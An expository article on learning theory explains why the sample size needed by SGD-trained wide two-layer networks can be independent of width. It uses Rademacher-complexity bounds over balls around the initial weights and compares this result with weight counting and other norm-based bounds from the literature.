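# Generalisation bounds for SGD on wide two-layer networks, and why the sample size needed can be independent of width

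## What is being bounded, and why might a wider network need more data?

A generalisation bound is a proved limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training examples. For most of the history of machine learning, such bounds grew with the number of adjustable parameters in the model. Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples (they are "overparameterised"), and people train them until they fit those examples almost perfectly, yet many still predict well on new data. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, write that conventional wisdom would consider such models "doomed to overfit".

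The problem is simplest to study in networks with a single hidden layer. Each neuron added to that layer makes the network wider and brings its own set of weights, so the number of weights can exceed the number of examples by any amount. Under conditions that must be stated carefully, the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the width. One explanation is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, leaves the weights close to their random starting values.

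### The network and its losses

The network has the form

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), with j running from 1 to m.

The input x is a vector of d numbers, scaled so that its length is at most 1. The width, m, is the number of hidden neurons. Neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ with d entries and computes σ(wⱼ · x), where σ is the activation function. The network's output is the sum of these values with signs aⱼ = ±1. The activation is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0), is one example. The signs aⱼ are chosen independently, with equal probability, before training and then stay fixed. The hidden weights start as independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and only these weights change during training. The vectors wⱼ are the rows of an m × d matrix W, whose starting value is W₀.

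The factor 1/√m keeps the starting output from growing with the width m. At the start of training, each term aⱼσ(wⱼ · x) is a random number of order 1 with a random sign. A sum of m such numbers has typical size √m, and dividing by √m cancels this growth. For a ReLU network and an input of length 1, the starting output has a standard deviation of about 0.71 whether m is ten or ten million. Lei and Xie note that output weights of size 1/√m are a common choice in existing analyses.

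The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the output f(x) matches the correct label y. At each step, SGD takes one example or a small batch, computes the gradient of the loss on it with respect to W, and moves W a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose the training data are n independent examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) from an unknown distribution. The training loss is the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over these examples. The expected loss is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the whole distribution, which users of the network care about but cannot observe. The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss. If the gap is small and SGD also makes the training loss low, then the expected loss must be low. A small gap alone is not enough, because a network that always outputs zero also has a small gap but is useless.

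A bound on the gap translates into a sample size. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the sample size needed is the smallest n that guarantees a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This n might grow with the width m.

### Why training makes the gap hard to control

Take a function that someone fixed before drawing any data, and a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random numbers whose mean is the expected loss, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far their average can stray:

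probability that the gap exceeds ε ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a gap of at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.015. The argument doesn't use the function's complexity, so the bound is the same for ten weights as for ten billion, which is why a held-out test set works so well.

A trained network is different, because SGD chose it using the same examples that are used to measure its training loss. Suppose twenty examples have coin-flip labels, and 2²⁰ functions (about a million) each predict every label at random. Each function has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all twenty right, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The best function on the training data will therefore probably have a perfect score, yet it will be right only half the time on new data.

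Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes the mistake of applying Hoeffding's inequality to the trained function as if it were fixed. Each function has its own collection of misleading datasets, on which its training loss is far from its expected loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, each collection is improbable, but the inequality does not determine which datasets are in it. It therefore allows a worst case in which every dataset is misleading for the function that training on it produces.

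The classical fix is uniform convergence, a guarantee that with high probability the gap is small for every function in a class at once. The guarantee therefore covers whichever function in the class training produces, without any analysis of how training found it. This generality is convenient but may also be a weakness. Nagarajan argues that in some overparameterised settings every bound of this type is too large to be useful.

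For a finite class of N functions the guarantee takes one line. The probability that at least one function has a gap above ε is no more than the sum of the N separate probabilities, so it is at most N·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives, for all N functions together,

gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Choosing among N functions adds only a term proportional to ln N to the number of examples needed. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a single fixed function needs 922 examples, and the million guessers above need 3,694, about four times as many.

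### Counting weights

The same formula gives a bound for neural networks if we count the functions a computer can represent. The network has dm trainable weights. If each is stored in 32 bits, there are 2^(32dm) possible settings, so ln N is about 22dm. The gap is then at most of order √(dm/n), and the sample size needed is of order dm/ε².

For images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. A network of width 1,000 then has 784,000 hidden weights, and with ε = 0.1 the formula requires about 870 million examples. A network of width 1,000,000 has 784 million hidden weights and requires about 870 billion examples. With only 60,000 examples, √(dm/n) is 3.6 at the smaller width and 114 at the larger. Both bounds are vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

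A similar bound holds for weights of unlimited precision. The classical measure in that case is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, quote the standard result that, with high probability, the error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most a constant times √(VC dimension/n). For networks with piecewise linear activations such as the ReLU, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives an upper bound on the VC dimension proportional to the number of weights, times the number of layers, times the logarithm of the number of weights. For two layers, this bound is again proportional to dm, up to a logarithmic factor.

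Intuitively, these numbers should grow with width because a wide ReLU network can compute anything a narrower one can (by setting the extra neurons' weights to zero and scaling up the rest) and more, so it has more ways to fit the training data by accident. But they are upper bounds, and they grow with m because the union bound sums over every possible setting of the weights, including settings that SGD would never reach from its starting point. A bound of 114 is therefore not evidence that the wide network generalises badly.

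### The random-label experiments

A cleverer argument that still used only the architecture could not bring the number down, as an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) shows. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced every training label in standard image datasets with a random one, then trained standard networks without changing the model, its size or the optimiser settings. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so they expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot. The networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

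The table gives their accuracies in per cent on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Every network in it was trained without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). On the real labels, every network reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Test, real labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
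| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The last row is close to the network defined above, except that its output weights are trainable too. On random labels its gap in error rate is about 89 percentage points. Now take any valid bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training procedure. All of these are the same for real and for random labels, so the bound must cover both cases, and it cannot be lower than about 0.89. On the real labels, then, it is nearly worthless, whatever the ingenuity of the proof. (The real gap for this network is itself about 49 points, which is hardly a success story. The contrast is far sharper for Inception,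 at 14 points against 90.)

The result was similar on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy there on random labels, without retuning. Networks also fitted CIFAR10 perfectly when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. When they randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with that fraction, up to the 90% expected from guessing. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d.

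Explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, helped a little in places, but the networks generalised about as well without it. Weight decay changed the two-layer network's test accuracy on real labels from 50.51% to 50.39%, and Inception's accuracy without augmentation from 85.75% to 86.03%. This suggests that regularisation keeping the networks simple is not the main reason they generalise.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well". That is right if the model class means everything the algorithm could produce on any labels. But the networks SGD reaches on real labels may lie in a much smaller class, and random labels may push it out of that class. A useful bound would then depend on some property of the trained weights that differs between the two cases. Nagarajan gives the norm of the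 weights as an example, since it might be large after training on noisy labels and small after training on clean ones. The idea that the size of the weights could matter more than their number goes back at least to a 1998 paper by Peter Bartlett, who proved a bound of that kind for networks with sigmoid activations. For the two-layer network, the natural candidate is the displacement W − W₀, which Lei and Xie report is often far smaller than W.

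### Measuring a class by its fit to noise

To exploit a restriction on the weights one needs a measure of complexity that responds to it, and a count of weights does not. Rademacher complexity does. Take a class F of functions and a set of n inputs, and attach to each input a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance. For each draw of the signs, find the function in F whose outputs correlate best with them, and average the result over all draws:

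R(F) = average over signs of [ the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

This is the empirical version, for one particular set of inputs. Averaging it over random sets of n inputs gives Rₙ(F).

Two inputs are enough to show how the complexity behaves. If F contains a single function, the random signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. Now suppose F contains two functions, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. When the two signs agree, one of the functions matches them and scores 1. When they differ, both functions score 0. Each case is equally likely, so the complexity is 1/2. If F contains functions for all four patterns of ±1 on the two inputs, every draw of signs is matched by some function, and the complexity is 1. With 100 inputs, the complexity of the two constant functions falls to about 0.08, because a long random sequence usually has nearly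 equal numbers of +1s and −1s. A class that can produce every pattern still has a complexity of 1, however many inputs there are.

The definition uses only the functions' outputs. Rewriting each weight of a linear function as a product of two weights doubles the parameter count but changes neither the set of functions nor its complexity. This makes the measure suitable for wide networks.

The main theorem connects this to the gap. For a loss between 0 and 1, write ℓ∘F for the loss class, the functions (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) with f in F. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

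gap ≤ 2Rₙ(ℓ∘F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bartlett and Mendelson prove a version for classification. Their constants look different because their definition of the complexity includes a factor of 2 and an absolute value.

The first step of the proof shows that the largest gap over the whole class is unlikely to be far above its mean. Replacing one of the n examples changes this gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's generalisation of Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds its mean by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The second step bounds the mean by replacing the expected loss with the average loss on a hypothetical second, independent sample of n examples. The gap then becomes a sum of differences in loss between paired examples. Swapping the two examples in a pair flips the sign of their difference but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so each difference can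 be given a random sign without changing the mean. Splitting the signed sum into one part for each sample gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2.

When the class F contains a single function, the complexity Rₙ(ℓ∘F) is zero and the theorem reduces to Hoeffding's bound for a fixed function. When F can fit every pattern of ±1 labels and the loss counts mistakes, Rₙ(ℓ∘F) is 1/2 and the bound is at least 1, which is vacuous. The random-label experiments show that unrestricted networks are at or near this second extreme.

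One obstacle remains, since the theorem concerns the losses while any restriction on the weights controls the network's outputs. The contraction lemma bridges the two. If φ is L-Lipschitz, so that it changes by at most L per unit change in its argument, then

R(φ∘F) ≤ L · R(F).

We handle the examples one at a time. For the first, we fix every sign except s₁ and average over s₁. If f maximises the expression when s₁ = +1 and g maximises it when s₁ = −1, the average contains the difference φ(f(x₁)) − φ(g(x₁)), which is at most L·|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|. The remaining terms are symmetric in f and g, so we can label the two functions so that f(x₁) is the larger value and drop the absolute value. The average is therefore at most the same expression with L·f(x₁) in place of φ(f(x₁)). Repeating this for the other examples removes φ entirely. The argument also works when φ differs between examples, as it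 does here because the loss depends on the label yᵢ.

The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps between the two values. The usual substitute is the ramp loss. For labels ±1, it equals 1 when y·f(x) is negative, falls linearly to 0 as y·f(x) rises from 0 to a chosen margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. The ramp loss is never less than the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the error rate.

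With the loss out of the way, the theorem becomes

gap ≤ 2L·Rₙ(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose the class satisfies Rₙ(F) ≤ C/√n for some number C. Then a sample of size

n = (2LC + √(ln(1/δ)/2))² / ε²

is enough. For L = 1, C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 this comes to 1,238 examples. If C is instead √(dm), as weight counting would have it, the same formula asks for about 314 million examples at width 1,000 and 314 billion at width 1,000,000.

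So width can affect this sample size only through C, which depends on the choice of F. F may depend on the starting weights W₀, since these are drawn independently of the data, but it must not depend on the training examples. It must be large enough to contain the network that SGD returns, and small enough that C stays constant as m grows. The leading candidate is the set of networks whose weights lie within a limited distance of W₀.

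## Why can a ball around the starting weights be equally simple at every width?

The per-neuron ball contains every setting of the weights in which each neuron's weight vector is at most B/√m from its starting value, where m is the number of neurons and B is chosen in advance. The set of functions these networks compute has Rademacher complexity at most B/√n for n samples at every width, because the distance each weight vector can move shrinks as the number of neurons grows.

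Each neuron may move only a tiny distance from its starting weights. For images with d = 784, a neuron's starting weight vector has a length of about 28. With B = 2 and 10,000 neurons, it may move by at most 0.02.

### The derivation

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, prove the bound for the network defined above with ReLU activations. Their argument works for any 1-Lipschitz activation. Fix the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the starting weights and the output signs aⱼ. Multiplying the definition of the complexity by n gives

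n·R(F) = average over s of [ max over W in the ball of Σᵢ sᵢ · (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · xᵢ) ].

Now swap the two sums, so that each neuron has its own term. Neuron j's term depends only on wⱼ, and the ball restricts each neuron without regard to the others. The maximum of the sum is therefore the sum of m separate maxima:

n·R(F) = (1/√m) Σⱼ average over s of [ max over wⱼ of Σᵢ sᵢ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · xᵢ) ].

Next, we remove the activation. Since aⱼ is +1 or −1, the function t ↦ aⱼσ(t) is 1-Lipschitz, so by the contraction lemma, replacing aⱼσ(wⱼ · xᵢ) with wⱼ · xᵢ cannot decrease the average.

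What remains is linear in the weights, so we can separate the start from the movement. Write wⱼ = wⱼ,₀ + u, where u has length at most B/√m. Then

Σᵢ sᵢ (wⱼ · xᵢ) = Σᵢ sᵢ (wⱼ,₀ · xᵢ) + u · Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ.

The starting term doesn't depend on u, and it averages to zero because each sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1, which leaves only the contribution from the movement. The best u points in the direction of the vector Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ, so the maximum is B/√m times the length of that vector.

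This length is at most √n on average. When we expand its square, the cross terms sᵢsₖ(xᵢ · xₖ) average to zero, which leaves Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖². This is at most n, since every input has length at most 1. The average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length, hence √n. Putting the pieces together,

R(F) ≤ (1/n) · (1/√m) · m · (B/√m) · √n = B/√n.

The width m enters the bound on the ball's complexity in three places. The network's output scaling contributes a factor of 1/√m, the number of neurons contributes m, and the limit on how far each neuron's weights can move from their starting values contributes another 1/√m. These factors multiply to 1, so the bound does not depend on m.

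For the ball to stay equally simple at every width, the distance each neuron may move from its starting weights must shrink as the width m grows. If that distance is at most ρ, Ji and Telgarsky's bound for n samples is ρ√(m/n). If every neuron could move a distance of 1 at every width, the bound would grow as √m.

A simpler calculation checks the cancellation. For any input x and any W in the ball, the output differs from the starting output by at most

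(1/√m) Σⱼ |σ(wⱼ · x) − σ(wⱼ,₀ · x)| ≤ (1/√m) · m · (B/√m) = B.

The same three factors of m cancel, so although each neuron moves by only 0.02 in the example above, the network's output can change by up to 2 if all the movements shift it in the same direction. For a wide ReLU network the limit is nearer 1, because about half of the neurons are inactive on any given input. A change of 1 is still enough to reverse the sign of a typical starting output, which is around 0.71.

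Limiting the output to size B is not enough to make the class simple, because a class that could choose +B or −B freely at every input would have complexity B however many examples there were. The extra factor of 1/√n arises because each neuron has a single displacement u for all n examples. If the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, the best u matches every sign, but its component along each input is only 1/√n of its length. With the activation σ(t) = t, every step of the derivation is then an equality and the complexity is exactly B/√n, so no better bound can hold for all 1-Lipschitz activations and all inputs.

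### How many examples this requires

The bound B/√n holds for every set of n inputs, so it also holds for the average Rₙ(F). For an L-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, the general theorem then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every network in the ball,

gap ≤ 2LB/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The earlier sample-size formula therefore applies with C = B. For B = 2, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it gives (4 + 1.517)²/0.1², or about 3,044 examples, whether the network has a thousand neurons or a million. For the same ε and δ, counting weights gave 314 million examples for a thousand neurons and 314 billion for a million. With 60,000 examples, the ball's bound on the gap is about 0.023 at both widths.

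The sample size does depend heavily on B and L. Raising B from 2 to 10 increases it to about 46,300. L = 1 corresponds to a ramp loss with margin 1, which Lei and Xie use to evaluate their bounds after training with a different loss. Smaller margins require more examples. With B = 2, a margin of 0.1 makes L equal to 10 and raises the sample size to about 172,000.

B must also be fixed before seeing the data, but how far the weights move is known only after training. The usual solution is to prove the bound for B = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with failure probabilities δ/2, δ/4, δ/8, δ/16 and so on. These add up to at most δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and after training one can use the bound for the smallest ball that contains the network. If that ball has B = 2, the bound requires about 240 extra examples, or 3,284 in all.

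Nothing so far shows that SGD ends inside a ball with a modest B, since that depends on training. The per-neuron ball is also only one way to limit movement. It lies inside the Frobenius ball of radius B, where a few neurons can account for most of the movement.

### Why the centre is W₀ and not zero

Many older bounds measure the size of the weights themselves, which amounts to using a ball centred on zero, but the random starting weights are already far from zero. W₀ has md independent standard Gaussian entries, so its Frobenius norm is about √(md). With d = 784, this is about 885 at width 1,000 and 28,000 at width 1,000,000. The norm varies very little between random draws. At width 1,000, the chance that the squared norm differs from md by 2% or more is below 10⁻¹⁶, by a standard inequality quoted in *Generalization in Deep Networks* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019).

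*Random Feature Amplification* (2022) bounds the complexity of two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are ±1/√m, as here, and whose first-layer weights lie in a Frobenius ball of radius R around zero. For inputs of length at most 1, the complexity is at most 2R/√n. The ball must include W₀, so R must be about √(md), and the bound becomes 2√(md/n). With 60,000 examples, this is about 7.2 at width 1,000 and 229 at width 1,000,000. These values are exactly twice the bound of √(dm/n) from counting weights, so measuring the norm from zero does not improve on that bound.

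A tighter proof alone would not solve the problem, because a ball around zero that is large enough to contain the starting network also contains very different networks. At width 1,000, for example, we could set the weights of all neurons with negative output signs to zero and point the other neurons at a single input, keeping the same total norm as W₀. The output on that input would be about 626, compared with a typical starting output of 0.71. SGD would have to travel very far from W₀ to reach this network, but both networks are the same distance from zero.

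Nagarajan and Kolter make a similar point about deeper networks. They prove that in untrained networks with more than two layers, the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms grows with width. But an untrained network has learned nothing from the data, so its generalisation gap obeys the bound for a single fixed function, which doesn't depend on width. As width increases, most random starting points get further from zero and from each other. We therefore have little reason to expect SGD to go near zero, and a norm measured from zero depends mostly on the random starting weights.

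Centring the ball on W₀ avoids this problem. The starting function may be complicated, but adding the same fixed function to every member of a class leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. In the derivation, the starting function's term averaged to zero.

The argument requires W₀ to be independent of the training examples. Suppose someone trains a network until it has memorised the data, calls the result W₀, and then trains it for zero further steps on the same data. The displacement is zero, so the formula with B = 0 would give a tiny gap, but the true gap could be large. Weights pretrained on a separate dataset can still be used as W₀, since the derivation doesn't rely on W₀ being Gaussian.

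The bound can also cover several random starts. If someone trains from 100 starting points and keeps the network with the lowest training loss, the bound must hold for all 100 balls, so δ becomes δ/100. In the worked example, this raises the requirement from 3,044 examples to about 3,777.

### An early published form

*Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) includes an early version of this bound as a lemma. Ji and Telgarsky trace the method of treating each hidden neuron separately to Bartlett and Mendelson's 2002 paper, and a similar bound to Percy Liang's 2016 Stanford lecture notes. The bound in the notes did not include starting weights, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues observed that it still holds with them.

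Their network has ReLU activations and k outputs, with no 1/√m scaling factor. The hidden weights and biases start as Gaussians with variance 1/m, and the output weights as Gaussians with a small standard deviation εₐ. SGD trains only the hidden weights, as it does here. The loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz.

They measure displacement by the largest distance that any single neuron has moved, written as a (2,∞) norm. If this distance is at most τ, their lemma bounds the complexity of each output by a quantity of order εₐmτ/√n, up to logarithmic factors. With the scaling used here, where output weights have size 1/√m and τ = B/√m, this becomes B/√n. Their proof starts from a single neuron's linear displacement, which has complexity of order τ/√n. Adding the neuron's starting weights does not change this, because they form a "singleton class". Summing over neurons then multiplies the complexity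 by the total size of the output weights, which is of order εₐm.

In their own scaling, the target accuracy sets εₐ, which depends on m at most through logarithms. The allowance τ must therefore shrink like 1/m rather than 1/√m. They show that SGD stays within this allowance for as many steps as their theorem needs.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose their norm so that their bound would suit a network that spreads what it learns evenly over all its neurons. They objected that the norms in earlier bounds stay constant as the network widens only if the number of neurons with non-zero weights also stays roughly constant, which "more or less reduces the problem to the non-overparameterized case".

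The main theorem compares the trained network with the best function in a class of smaller networks that have smooth activations. For activations such as the sine or the sigmoid, with p neurons in the smaller network, the average expected loss along the path of SGD comes within ε of the best in the class after

T = poly(k, p, log m)/ε²

steps, where poly stands for some polynomial. Since each step uses one example, T is also a limit on the number of different examples needed. This is the sense in which they call the sample complexity almost independent of the number of parameters. The word "almost" refers to the powers of log m, and log m only doubles when the width goes from a thousand to a million. One source of these logarithms is their Gaussian output weights. The largest of m Gaussian draws grows slowly with m, and a neuron with a large output weight also receives large gradients. Signs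 of ±1 avoid this.

The theorem applies only above a width threshold, which is polynomial in 1/ε and in the complexity of the target functions. The published generalisation argument needs a training set of order 1/ε⁴. The paper says a more complicated proof gives 1/ε², but omits it for simplicity. Neither the width threshold nor the 1/ε⁴ rate makes the required sample size grow polynomially with width.

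### Losses that are steep or unbounded

The contraction lemma requires the loss to be Lipschitz, and McDiarmid's inequality requires it to be bounded. If the loss lies between 0 and b, the last term of the bound is multiplied by b, as in Lei and Xie's theorem.

The squared loss, (f(x) − y)², violates both assumptions because neither its value nor its slope, 2|f(x) − y|, has an upper limit. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), is 1-Lipschitz but unbounded. As Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out, a convex function that is bounded everywhere must be constant, so no useful convex training loss meets the boundedness assumption over all possible outputs.

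The squared loss is often bounded and Lipschitz within the ball, because no network there has an output that differs from the starting output by more than B. Suppose the starting outputs lie between −S and S and the labels between −1 and 1. Then |f(x) − y| is at most M = S + B + 1, so the squared loss is at most M² and its Lipschitz constant L is 2M. With S = 1 and B = 2, the loss lies between 0 and 16 and L is 8. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required sample size is about 317,000. That is a hundred times more than before, partly because a tolerance of 0.1 is much stricter when losses can reach 16, but it still doesn't depend on width.

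The argument is weakest at S, which must cover every possible input. Ji and Telgarsky prove that, once m is at least 25 ln(2n/δ), all n starting outputs on the training set are at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)) in absolute value, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is about 5.3 for 3,044 examples and δ = 0.01, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the training set.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues deal with this by capping the loss at a value b, only in the analysis. With high probability no training example has a loss as high as b, so the cap leaves the training loss unchanged, and the theorem shows that the expected capped loss is small. Removing the cap adds a negligible amount to the expected loss, because the probability that the loss on a new example exceeds b falls faster than any power of m, while the loss in those cases is at most polynomial in m.

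For classification, the loss in the bound can also differ from the training loss. Ji and Telgarsky train with the logistic loss but apply the theorem to 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), which lies between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. This substitute is never larger than the logistic loss, so it is small on the training set whenever the logistic loss is. It is also at least 1/2 whenever the network makes a mistake, so the error rate is at most twice the substitute's expected value, which the theorem bounds.

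Without a restriction like the ball, the number of examples needed can be much larger. *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (Nguwi and Privault, 2026) studies losses such as the absolute error without assuming they are bounded. When the test data are independent of training, its bound shrinks as 1/√n. Without that independence, the bound shrinks only as n to the power −1/(d + k), where d is the number of inputs and k the number of outputs. With 784 inputs and one output, halving this second bound would take 2⁷⁸⁵ times as many examples.

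Nguwi and Privault's bound doesn't show that unbounded losses need this much data. It controls the gap through the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution and the sample, which covers every Lipschitz function of the data at once, a much larger class than the networks near W₀. They also assume bounded inputs and labels, so restricting the weights to the ball would bound their losses too, apart from the size of the starting output.

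### Training the output weights as well

So far the output signs aⱼ have stayed fixed. If SGD trains them too, the starting function no longer drops out, because the output weights can recombine the starting neurons in many ways. To isolate the effect, split the network's output into

(1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ [σ(wⱼ · x) − σ(wⱼ,₀ · x)] + (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ,₀ · x).

The left-hand sum contains the movement of the hidden weights. If no output weight exceeds D in absolute value, the sum's complexity is at most 2DB/√n, by an argument that Allen-Zhu and colleagues use. The factor of 2 appears because the output weights can now change sign.

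The right-hand sum, which is the extra term, is a single function when the output weights are fixed, so it adds nothing to the complexity. When the output weights vary, it is a linear model whose m features are the starting activations σ(wⱼ,₀ · x)/√m. If the vector of output weights moves a distance of at most A from its start, this model adds at most A/√n times the typical length of the feature vector to the complexity. For inputs of length 1 and ReLU activations, that length is about 0.71 at any width. Ji and Telgarsky show that, with high probability, it is at most 1 on every training input once the width exceeds a multiple of ln(n/δ). The extra term then adds at most A/√n, so the bound still does not depend on width.

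The choice of centre also matters for the output weights. The starting vector of output signs has length √m, so if we measure the output weights from zero, A must be at least √m and the extra term is of order √(m/n). Lei and Xie's bound has a term of this kind because they measure the hidden weights from W₀ but the output weights from zero. Their reason is that the two measurements are usually close for the output layer of trained networks. With the standard Gaussian start used here, their term would be about √(m/(2n)), or 2.9 for a million neurons and 60,000 examples.

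Lei and Xie state that the term does not increase with width under Kaiming initialisation, a common rule for scaling the random starting weights. When the output weights have constant total norm, this holds if the variance of the hidden weights falls in proportion to 1/m. If that variance stays fixed as the network widens, the term grows as √m.

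## Which measures of distance keep width out of the bound?

The per-neuron ball limits how far each neuron can move. Analyses of training usually control only the total displacement, which is the square root of the sum of the neurons' squared movements. The Frobenius ball contains all weights whose total displacement is at most B. It includes the per-neuron ball, as well as networks in which one neuron has moved the full distance B and the others have not moved. At width 10,000, that neuron has moved 100 times further than the per-neuron ball allows.

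The derivation for the per-neuron ball gives a poor bound here. It maximises over each neuron separately, so it must allow every neuron to move by B, the most that any one neuron could move. Ji and Telgarsky's bound of ρ√(m/n) then becomes B√(m/n). For B = 2 and 60,000 examples, this is 0.26 at width 1,000 and 8.2 at width 1,000,000.

In the Frobenius ball, the distances moved by the m neurons add up to at most B√m, not Bm, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The output therefore changes by at most (1/√m) · B√m = B, as in the per-neuron ball. With the activation σ(t) = t, the complexity is also at most B/√n, because the best displacement for any draw of the signs moves every neuron the same distance.

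So the extra √m looks like an artefact of the proof. It is hard to remove for other activations because the maximum comes after the draw of the random signs, and the best displacement can spend the whole budget on the neurons that happen to fit those signs. (Replacing the network with its linearisation also removes the factor, but only where the linearisation is accurate.)

### Early bounds around W₀

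Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measured the distance of the weights from a fixed reference matrix such as W₀. In Lei and Xie's restatement for two layers, the hidden layer contributes the (1,2)-norm of the displacement times the spectral norm of the output weights. The spectral norm of a matrix is the greatest length it can give a vector of length 1, and for output weights of ±1/√m it is 1. The (1,2)-norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of d totals, one for each input coordinate, where each total is the sum of the absolute weight changes over all neurons.

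If one neuron moves a distance B, the (1,2)-norm is B and the bound on the generalisation gap is of order B/√n, up to logarithmic factors that include the width. If all m neurons move by the same vector of length B/√m, the total displacement is still B, but the (1,2)-norm is B√m. The bound is therefore weak when movement is spread evenly across the neurons, which is the case the per-neuron ball handles best. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' objection to earlier norms applies here.

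Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues used the Frobenius norm instead, for ReLU networks. Their 2018 paper, *A PAC-Bayesian approach to spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, has a factor of √m in front of the total displacement. In *The role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks* (2019), they turned this factor into a separate term. For inputs of length 1 and a single output, Lei and Xie give the resulting gap as

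(‖W₀‖ · ‖v‖ + ‖W − W₀‖_F · ‖v‖ + √m) / √n,

up to constants and logarithms. Here ‖W₀‖ is the spectral norm of the starting weights, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector of output weights, and ‖W − W₀‖_F is the total displacement. With 60,000 examples, the last term alone is 0.13 at width 1,000 and 4.1 at width 1,000,000.

The added √m arises because we don't know in advance how the budget will be allocated across neurons. Neyshabur and colleagues began with a class in which each neuron has its own fixed budget, and the complexity of that class depends only on the square root of the sum of the squared budgets. But which neurons move depends on training, so the guarantee has to hold for every allocation. The number of such classes needed to cover all the allocations is exponential in m. A union bound over them adds the square root of the logarithm of that number, divided by √n, which is of order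 √(m/n).

### What is possible when the centre is zero

In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) studied the size of W itself rather than its distance from W₀. The output weights in their networks can also vary, as long as the vector of output weights has length at most b. They derived lower bounds by counting the points that a class can shatter. A class shatters a set of points with margin ε if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some function in the class is at least ε above a fixed threshold on the points labelled 1 and at least ε below it on the others. Without assumptions about the data, the number of examples needed to learn to accuracy ε is at least on the order of the number of points the class can shatter.

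They first showed that limiting the spectral norm of W is not enough. Their theorem covers activations that are 1-Lipschitz on [−1, 1], with σ(0) = 0 and |σ(t) + σ(−t)| ≥ αt for all t between 0 and 1. The last condition forces a kink at zero, and the ReLU meets it with α = 1. If the spectral norm of W is at most B and the inputs have length at most 1, then in high enough dimension the networks can shatter

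c · α²b²B²m/ε²

points, where c is a constant, provided this number exceeds a constant times 1/α² + B² + m. The required sample size therefore grows in proportion to width.

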